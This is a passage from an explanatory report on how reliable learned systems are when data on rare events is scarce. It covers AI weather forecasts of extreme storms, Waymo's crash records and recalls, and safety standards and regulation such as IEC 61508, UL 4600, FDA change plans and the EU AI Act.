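| Complete | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean | Worse in that ocean, but many storms still fell well below 970 hectopascals |
| All strong cyclones removed | Pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals |

The researchers took the model trained without strong cyclones and started it from a storm that was already stronger than any in its training data. It forecast that the storm would weaken. People who relied on it would have prepared for a much milder storm, and nothing in the forecast would have warned them. The model scored about as well as the other versions on global weather, so the usual tests could not have revealed the problem.

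This model's training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from rising moist air, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, because they work in the same way.

The experiment is convincing about FourCastNet and cyclones, since the version trained without a random quarter of the data did well. The researchers expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation, but training 25 copies of a larger one would have taken far more computing power. They also tested no other kind of extreme weather.

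### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. According to the ERA5 reanalysis, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a 100-kilometre square around the city. The maximum for that area in the AI weather models' training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two of these models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

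The researchers consider two explanations for the success. One is extrapolation, in which a model uses weaker storms near Dubai to predict a stronger one. The other is what they call translocation, in which it applies what it has learned from equally strong storms elsewhere. The training data contained many similar storms in the same range of latitudes with at least as much rain, including one with 126 mm in 12 hours.

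To find out which explanation was right, they capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. They left the Dubai data unchanged, so a model extrapolating from local storms should have made much the same forecast as before. Instead, the forecast fell to slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted winds and pressure patterns correctly.

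This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on storms elsewhere. However, the altered data also taught the model, falsely, that powerful storms bring little rain. Removing those storms and retraining from scratch, as in the cyclone experiment, would have been a cleaner test, but it would have taken too much computation.

GraphCast also underestimated rainfall near the top of the global range. Five days ahead, it forecast peaks of only 30 to 60 mm for the five heaviest rainfalls from similar storms between 2020 and 2023, all above 90 mm, even though it had trained on stronger storms. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this underestimation to smoothing. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm quite accurately, so that case doesn't show that AI is better at such events.

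### Where a storm goes and how strong it gets

Forecasts of a cyclone's path rely mostly on large-scale winds, which are rarely unusual even when the storm is. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. For 41 cyclones in 2025, they converted each ensemble's forecast positions into a probability map and checked the probability at the storm's actual position. Google's FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the storms, and GenCast did better for 78%.

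Both AI models still forecast peak winds that were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. But the AI models had learned how wind and pressure are related in a storm. In their forecasts, stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as consistently as in the reference data, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 compared with −0.88.

The researchers included only storms that reached hurricane strength, and scored a storm's position only where enough forecasts in each ensemble contained the storm. The 90% figure therefore doesn't cover false alarms about storms that never formed.

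Forecasts of cyclone winds may be too weak because of the training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones because its grid is too coarse to resolve them. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model trained on both ERA5-style global data and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. It predicted wind strength better than the US weather agency's specialised regional model, with clear gains from half a day to just over three days ahead. Much of the earlier weakness therefore came from the training data. Physics-based models remain useful, because their consensus predicted wind strength better than the AI model at long lead times. An average that included both kinds of forecast was better than the physics-based consensus alone.

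A model can also forecast a storm poorly when the storm's strength is familiar but its behaviour is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on storms that turned sharply, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### Generating storms beyond the training data

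The strongest evidence that a network can go beyond its training data comes from StormGen, a model that generates possible storms instead of forecasting real ones. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues built it for engineers who have to design flood defences from short rainfall records (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026). StormGen takes the first hours of a storm in southeast Texas and a description of the kind of storm wanted, and generates many ways the rain could continue.

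The researchers withheld 96 periods of extreme rainfall from training, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. They gave StormGen the start of each storm and asked it to generate an extreme storm, without specifying the duration or intensity. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the actual duration and peak rainfall.

From one hour of rainfall data from Hurricane Harvey, StormGen generated multiple versions of the next 24 hours over two Houston watersheds. The median total was 268 mm, 60% above the 168 mm in the reference data, and one version in ten exceeded about 460 mm. The actual total was within the generated range. StormGen generally produces storms that are too long and too wet, so engineers can use it to test whether defences would cope with a severe storm, but not to estimate how often such storms will occur.

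These results conflict less with the cyclone experiment than they seem to. FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme, whereas the researchers instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm. They also withheld storms by their combination of duration and peak rainfall, so a withheld storm's duration and peak could each appear in the training data, but never together. Generating such a storm would require a new combination of familiar features, as in the Dubai forecast, but not necessarily a magnitude beyond any in the data.

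### Fields without known physics

The same distinction is useful in medicine. A disease that is new to one hospital but common in another country is like the Dubai storm, in that a model trained on scans from both places may detect it. A larger collection of existing scans may not help with a disease that no hospital has recorded, which is more like the missing cyclones.

Transfer between places is probably easier in weather than in most other fields. The same physical laws apply over Florida and Dubai, whereas hospitals use different scanners and definitions of disease, and economic rules vary by country and change over time. Relevant examples are also easier to identify in weather. Meteorologists could explain why storms outside the tropics did not help FourCastNet with tropical cyclones, but a doctor facing a new disease may not know which familiar diseases resemble it in relevant ways.

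Known physics can also make up for what a network has not learned. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 100 years of weather from a simplified physics-based climate model. On its own, the network gave the wrong frequency even for heatwaves that the climate model produced every few decades. They then used the network's forecasts only to choose which climate model simulations to continue and duplicate. With 400 simulations at a time, they accurately estimated the frequency of heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years. For very rare heatwaves, this method took up to about 100 times less computing than running the climate model alone.

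This method requires a simulator that stays accurate in conditions nobody has observed. A forecaster who doubts an AI model's mild forecast can compare it with a physics-based one the same day. A hospital facing a new disease has no comparable check because medicine has no such simulator for it.

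## Field records of driverless cars and incident reports

The most direct evidence on the reliability of driverless cars comes from their record on public roads, because no equations predict what drivers, children and road crews will do. The cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same kinds of street. The record does not yet support a similar claim about deaths or about freeways. It also includes several faults that every car in a fleet shared.

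### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo published. The intervals assume that crashes occur independently at a constant rate and that the human rate is known exactly.

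| Outcome of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. In an earlier peer-reviewed comparison, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%. That result was based on only 7.1 million miles and about three Waymo injury crashes. The mileage has since grown 38-fold, and the reduction has hardly changed.

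The benefit varies by type of crash, so a second peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), divided crashes into 11 groups. In Waymo's latest figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. For rear-end injury crashes, the figures were 88 and 169.

Waymo's own staff produced most of these results, but an independent study supports them. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

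The size of the benefit is less certain within a single city. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different crashes and years. Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense areas tend to have higher crash rates.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed if there were no deaths, but a single death would raise that requirement to about 435 million. RAND also based its figure on the death rate for all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

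All these figures combine many versions of the software. By June the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). A version that stayed in use for a month would cover about 17 million miles, over which human drivers would have 3.6 serious crashes. If the new version had none, that would be barely enough evidence that it was no worse than human drivers.

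### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. ArenaEV objects in *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* that the benchmark also includes old cars without modern safety equipment. In insurance data, however, the age of the cars makes little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models.

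A driverless car also has no driver to injure and often carries no passengers. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 52% of driverless cars in the federal crash reports were empty. In the crashes that Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when a passenger was aboard. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. They cannot account for most of Waymo's overall result, because airbags deploy even in empty cars, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82% too.

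A stronger criticism concerns the choice of roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo leaves freeways out of both sides of its comparison because it has too few freeway miles, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Its crash rates are therefore evidence only about the kinds of roads and weather the comparison covers, and can't support conclusions about driving on a snowy freeway.

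The companies also write the crash reports. Jang had a language model read the written accounts and judge which vehicle had run into the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven of them. The accounts therefore seem to make the automated cars look more passive than they were. This matters for studies of fault, but less for Waymo's totals, which count crashes regardless of who caused them.

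### Dangerous conduct without a crash

A crash rate leaves out dangerous behaviour that happened to hurt nobody. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, as WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* recounts. American drivers must stop for stopped school buses because children may be crossing. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), opened an investigation in October, citing media reports. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. NHTSA then asked Waymo whether it would do so.

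Waymo finished updating its software in November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles the next month. A software recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the company can usually repair its cars over the air. But the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining further cases that occurred in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked, since most of the violations came after it (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)).

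Stopped school buses are a common sight in American cities. Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for them and then drove on, in one case while a student was crossing. The cars had probably detected the bus, so an alarm for unfamiliar objects would not have helped. The failure also gives reason to doubt how much repairs help, because Waymo knew exactly what was wrong and had its own recordings to test against.

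In June 2026 Waymo also recalled more than 3,800 cars over a fault on freeways (Dent (2026), in *Waymo Recalls Over 3,800 Robotaxis That Might Drive Onto Closed Freeways*). According to NHTSA, the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a repair, and later resumed it. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. On 10 November, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

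California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. Nobody had been hurt, and none of these incidents would have appeared in Waymo's crash comparison, which excludes freeways.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

The worst known failure of a driverless taxi involved Cruise, then owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging.

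Pedestrians and collisions are both standard cases for driving software, and pulling over after a crash is normally the safe thing to do. It was dangerous here only because someone was under the car. Developers could have tested each part of this event separately without discovering the problem. This happened to only one car, but others running the same software could have done the same thing.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across a large part of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions at once and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. During the outage, the cars sent more requests than the staff could answer quickly.

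One dark traffic light is a routine problem, but this many at once was new. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, eight or nine workers can handle the requests, provided they are evenly spread. If each car instead meets a dark signal every three minutes and asks for help each time, the company needs about 167 workers. Remote help is therefore a good backup for isolated problems but not for one that affects the whole city.

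Some investigations concern situations that are hard but not new. In January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries (NHTSA). Waymo says its cars regularly encounter pedestrians who appear suddenly from behind parked vehicles.

### One fault in every car

Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make mistakes for different reasons. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that in the three incidents on 9 November, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on Highway 101. If the software misreads a closure, the second and third cars are almost certain to make the same error as the first, so their errors are not independent.

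On 30 November Rivers reported two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One was for the closed lanes, and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand.

Shared software also has an advantage, because an operator can correct or restrict every car within days, which no authority could do with human drivers. But this helps only after someone notices the fault. A television station and a school district revealed the school-bus failures, and a company that relies on crash reports could miss a fault that has not yet caused a crash.

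### How operators narrow the open world

Waymo restricts its cars to an operational domain, which it can narrow when something goes wrong. In 2026 it found that its cars might slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. According to NHTSA, the company had no permanent fix, so it set stricter weather limits and updated the maps for every affected car by 20 April. Even before the November ban, Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

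These restrictions can exclude a whole class of road or weather, but they make the service less useful. They work less well for conditions that can appear anywhere. A road crew can close a lane overnight, after the latest map update, and a police officer can direct traffic at any junction. To stay within a domain that excludes such events, a car must first recognise them, which is what the cars had failed to do. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the November ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway service in California in 2026.

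Operators also expand in steps. Waymo begins with trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes the argument for this "confidence bootstrapping", in which each period of safe driving justifies somewhat more exposure. Early claims of safety may be wrong, and a small fleet limits the damage if they are.

Gradual expansion is good at finding common faults but can miss rare ones. A fault that occurs once in ten million miles has about a 10% chance of appearing in a new service's first million miles. In a fleet driving four million miles a week, the same fault would appear about every two and a half weeks. A larger fleet can therefore reveal problems that were present from the start, even if the software and roads have not changed.

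### What new cities show

Atlanta is the newest of the five cities in Waymo's comparison. Waymo's cars had about seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about 56. That is a reduction of 87%, with an interval of roughly 74% to 95%. The reduction in Austin was 84%. IIHS had found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes in Austin was 4% above the human rate, but the IIHS data ended in 2024, when Waymo had only just begun to drive there.

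This is good evidence that the ability to avoid ordinary crashes transfers between these cities, and it is stronger than the evidence available for most medical models at a second hospital. The evidence for serious crashes is much weaker. Waymo had none in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had about a 15% chance of having none.

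Waymo chose these cities and entered each one when it judged its cars ready, so the cities are not a random sample. The school-bus violations in Austin and Atlanta occurred while Waymo's injury crash rates in both cities were far below those of human drivers.

### Incident reports without mileage

Waymo is the only large American operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so the public cannot calculate crash rates for the others from their crash reports. The 19 school-bus violations in Austin show that the fault exists, but nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars handled correctly, or how often human drivers in Austin pass a stopped school bus illegally.

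Incident reports without mileage can still show what kinds of crashes occur. Jang collected 2,450 incidents from all companies and compared how common each type of crash was among driverless and human crashes. The share of driverless crashes that involved a turn across oncoming traffic was less than half the human share, and the share that involved only one vehicle was at most 56% of the human share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car was usually in front.

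Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as human drivers. These crashes still make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% expected with human drivers, because other types of crash fell even more. Someone with only the incident reports would see the high share but not the rate per mile, and might wrongly conclude that the cars have a special problem with rear-end collisions.

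Reporting practices can also create false patterns. Companies often tow a driverless car after a minor collision because it cannot resume driving by itself. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as severe, severe reversing crashes looked ten times as common as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, there were no severe reversing crashes.

An incident rate is of little use if the mileage and the incidents cover different driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles, which looks close to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. But the incidents came from several states and included near misses, while the miles came only from California. The paper warns against relying on the comparison.

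### Clustered events in the field data

Even with the right mileage, analysts can misjudge a trend if failures come in runs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* demonstrates this with 479 disengagements, when test cars left autonomous mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. It models the expected number in month t as:

expected events = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

A negative β means that the rate per mile is falling. The usual Poisson model assumes that events are independent, in which case monthly counts vary around their expected value with a variance equal to that value. The paper checks this with a dispersion factor:

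φ = (1/df) Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Here df is the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. If events are independent, φ should be close to 1. If disengagements always came in pairs, φ would be 2, and 200 events would carry as much information as 100 independent ones. To allow for this, the paper multiplies the standard errors by √φ, and the intervals below use these larger errors.

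| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | φ | Monthly change in rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, while Pony AI had the fewest at almost three times Waymo's rate. Waymo's rate seems to be falling slightly before the correction for clustering, but the corrected data are also compatible with no improvement, and the paper recommends continued monitoring instead of a claim of progress. Cruise and Pony AI improved with or without the correction.

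The correction widens the intervals but doesn't explain why events cluster. The cause could be a bad month, a change of routes or new cars in the fleet. The records also come from old test drives with people at the wheel, and a disengagement count misses any danger the person didn't notice.

Clustering of this size would not change the main result on crashes. If φ were 2 for Waymo's 183 injury crashes, the interval for the reduction would widen only from 79–85% to about 78–86%. But φ measures past clustering, and these records contain nothing like the cluster that a faulty update could cause by making many cars crash on the same day. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 55 serious crashes so far. In a fleet of 4,488 cars, a fault that caused a serious crash in one car in 80 before Waymo could stop the fleet would cancel out that reduction.

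## What to demand before high-stakes deployment

Regulators, hospitals and manufacturers must decide how much evidence to require before a learned system makes decisions that could kill someone. Existing rules set four kinds of standard: a maximum failure rate, performance at least as good as a person's, a written argument that the system is safe under stated conditions, and local testing followed by gradual release. Where data are scarce, developers usually cannot prove a very low failure rate, and a system that meets any one of the other standards may still have serious untested risks. But a hospital can often use a model without proof of a very low failure rate if it limits what the model decides and keeps a doctor who can catch its mistakes.

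### A maximum failure rate

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. It has four safety integrity levels, each of which limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Engineers choose a level for each function by considering how bad an accident would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could escape it.

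| Level | Functions needed at most once a year: failures per demand | Functions needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

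Aviation's target is as strict as the bottom of that table. For large airliners, regulators allow each type of catastrophic system failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. European guidance explains where the figure comes from. Older airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and their systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each a hundredth of that rate:

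10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

A numerical target lets people debate in public how much risk to accept, and then check whether a system stays within that limit. Engineers can also divide the permitted risk among the parts of a system, as they do in aviation.

Nobody can test a system for billions of hours, and airliners fly with software that hasn't been tested for that long. Regulators apply failure-rate targets mainly to hardware, because engineers can measure how often parts break. They judge software by how its developers wrote and checked it. For the most critical functions, developers have to trace the code to written requirements and test it against them. IEC 61508 treats software in much the same way.

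This solution does not work for a deep network, because no written requirement defines what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. The National Academies point out that the training data take the place of a specification and are always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. An assessor therefore has neither the billion hours of testing nor the traceable code. A numerical target is still useful for failures common enough to count, and for a whole system in which a simple backup limits the damage the network can do.

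### Verified accuracy in every scenario

The National Academies conclude in Finding 3-8 that today's learned components do not yet meet the standards of safety-critical engineering. The statistics behind these components give rare events little weight, and there is no guarantee that they will work equally well in every condition they meet in use. The Academies propose redesigning the components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational domain.

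Designers first divide the operational domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain. For each scenario, they set an accuracy target, which is stricter where mistakes do more harm, and specify how much training data is needed and how varied it must be. During training, they penalize mistakes in dangerous scenarios more heavily. A separate team then collects its own test data and measures accuracy in each scenario. The National Academies also suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, because agreement between them is evidence that the requirements are sound.

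Limits for each scenario protect against changes in the mix of cases. If scenario s makes up a share wₛ of all cases and the system's error rate in it is eₛ, the overall error rate is:

Σ wₛ eₛ ≤ the largest eₛ

The scenarios' shares add up to 1, so the average failure rate cannot exceed the rate in the worst scenario, however common each scenario becomes. A car that fails far more often in heavy rain than in dry weather might pass a test of its average failure rate, but it would fail a test that limits its failure rate in heavy rain, which would reveal the problem before the car moved to a wetter town.

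Testing grows with the number of scenarios in the catalogue. For a limit of one failure in 1,000, each scenario takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so 100 scenarios take 300,000. A developer who wants 95% confidence that all 100 limits hold together needs about 7,600 trials per scenario, or 760,000 in total. In an open-ended setting, the catalogue will also be incomplete. The National Academies consider an industrial robot's surroundings reasonably predictable and a car's much less so.

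The word "verified" can also mislead, because in practice developers can only verify accuracy by testing. In their research agenda, the National Academies report that mathematical methods for proving properties of networks work on small collections of tiny images, but are orders of magnitude short of handling the networks that cars use for vision. They consider it infeasible to scale these methods up to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models. The proofs also mostly cover small changes to pixels, whereas snow is a bigger concern for drivers.

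Finding 3-8 is therefore a research goal that buyers cannot require a large network to meet in full today. They can still require a separate test for each known danger. Such a test would have shown that the skin-photograph network, which looked accurate overall, missed most melanomas.

### Performance at least as good as a person's

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A human benchmark is attractive because society already lets people do the job, so a safer replacement should reduce harm. It also takes much less evidence to verify than a target of one failure in a billion hours, because people make mistakes often enough for researchers to count them.

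Whether a driverless car counts as safer can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose that drunk, tired and distracted people drive 10% of all miles and cause 40% of crashes. Everyone else then causes 60% of crashes over 90% of the miles, a rate one-third below the average. A driverless car would need a third fewer crashes than the average driver to match a careful and competent one. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would easily beat both, but a car with a 20% reduction would beat only the average driver.

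In medicine, the alternative to a model might be a specialist, a tired junior doctor at night, or nobody. Mukundan and colleagues argue that the relevant comparison is between the options feasible in the intended setting. A model that is worse than a specialist may still help a clinic that has none, though the clinic would need evidence from similar places.

Equal or better average performance can also hide new kinds of harm. Suppose doctors miss 50 of every 1,000 dangerous cases and a model misses 40. If the model's 40 are all among the doctors' 50, replacing the doctors makes no patient worse off. But if 20 of the 40 are obvious tumours that any doctor would have seen, the model saves 30 patients and harms 20 who would have been safe.

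Some people would accept this trade because patients do not know in advance which group they will be in, and each one's risk falls from 5% to 4%. That argument fails if the new mistakes mainly affect an identifiable group, such as patients with a certain implant, because that group's risk rises. It is also weaker if one software fault could affect every hospital on the same day, unlike the mistakes of separate doctors.

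A better average is therefore not enough. A regulator could also set separate limits for each group known to be at risk and for mistakes that a competent person would hardly ever make. A regulator who looked only at crash rates would have had no reason to act against Waymo, whose cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers but repeatedly drove past stopped school buses.

A trial that compares people using a system with people working as usual is the best evidence for this standard, but Mukundan and colleagues stress that it supports only the combination of model, clinicians and workflow it tested. If the clinicians were correcting the model's errors, the trial is no evidence that the model would be safe without them.

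### A safety case for stated conditions

When failures are too rare to count, or there is no human record to compare with, a developer can write a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars and lorries, is built on this idea. Developers can choose their own designs and tests, but they must support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. The National Academies describe the result as a clear chain of justification covering design decisions, risk assessments, testing and measures to reduce harm.

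International standards for road vehicles add more specific requirements. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. A learned system also needs ISO 21448, from 2022, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a camera and its network can work as designed and still mistake a white lorry for the sky. Developers following ISO 21448 reduce the known dangerous scenarios by improving the design, and search for unknown ones by testing on roads and in simulation. The manufacturer has to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, gives guidance on AI components in road vehicles.

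A good safety case also specifies in advance what happens if its evidence fails. Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar document, called a Validity Case, for AI systems that make claims about people. If the evidence for a claim is too weak, the institution must narrow the permitted use, collect more evidence or withdraw the claim, and may have to reconsider past decisions. They also warn against averaging the parts of an assessment into one risk score, because strong evidence on one point could hide a serious weakness on another. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, the definition of failure must include unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as well as wrong answers.

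The main weakness of a safety case is that its writers usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military aircraft with an approved safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the dangers that destroyed it.

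Independent review reduces this bias. The National Academies recommend that separate teams build and test a system, and that the testing team collect its own data. A reviewer can also ask what observation would prove the argument wrong, and check whether the developer has looked for it. Neither measure removes the risk that everyone involved has overlooked the same thing.

A safety case also depends on the system's ability to stay within the stated conditions. The National Academies point out that a car often has to use learned components to recognise fog or darkness, and that these make mistakes too. Suppose 1% of trips are foggy and the car fails to detect the fog on a tenth of those. It will then drive in fog on one trip in 1,000. If it crashes 100 times as often in fog as in clear weather, those trips will raise its total crashes by about 10%. The safety case should therefore include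 the fog detector's error rate. That rate is easier to measure than how well a system detects novelties, because testers can collect examples of fog.

### Planned updates in the United States

Evidence gathered before release becomes outdated as the software and its surroundings change. The fourth kind of standard therefore requires testing the system where it will be used, releasing it gradually and continuing to monitor it.

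The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and normally has to review significant changes to them. This discourages manufacturers from improving a device's model often. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes a way to approve planned changes in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan with the original application, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one.

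The version this guidance replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the method for making changes into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For example, the company with the scan-reading model could submit a plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, which would specify how many patients the new test set needs, the lowest acceptable sensitivity, and what the company will do if the new version falls short. Such FDA guidance is a recommendation, not a legal requirement, so companies can propose another approach.

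These plans help when software changes faster than trials can finish, as happened with MASAI. They are less useful against changes in the world, because a manufacturer can plan for a new scanner but not for a disease nobody has seen. They also don't establish how well the model works at any one hospital, where differences in patients and record-keeping can matter more than the software version.

Monitoring can reveal such local problems only if the hospital learns the correct diagnoses. If a doctor relies on a model that misses a tumour, the records will show a healthy patient until the tumour causes symptoms. The hospital therefore has to follow up the patients the model cleared as well as those it flagged.

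Gradual release exposes the first patients or passengers to a system whose risks are still uncertain, but a full release would expose everyone to those risks.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written similar duties into law. Article 15 of its AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning after its release, developers must also guard against feedback loops, in which its own biased outputs become later inputs.

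Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the later date covers medical devices, so it would apply to the scan-reading model.

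The duties may also narrow. The amended text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit specific requirements where other product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which come under separate legislation.

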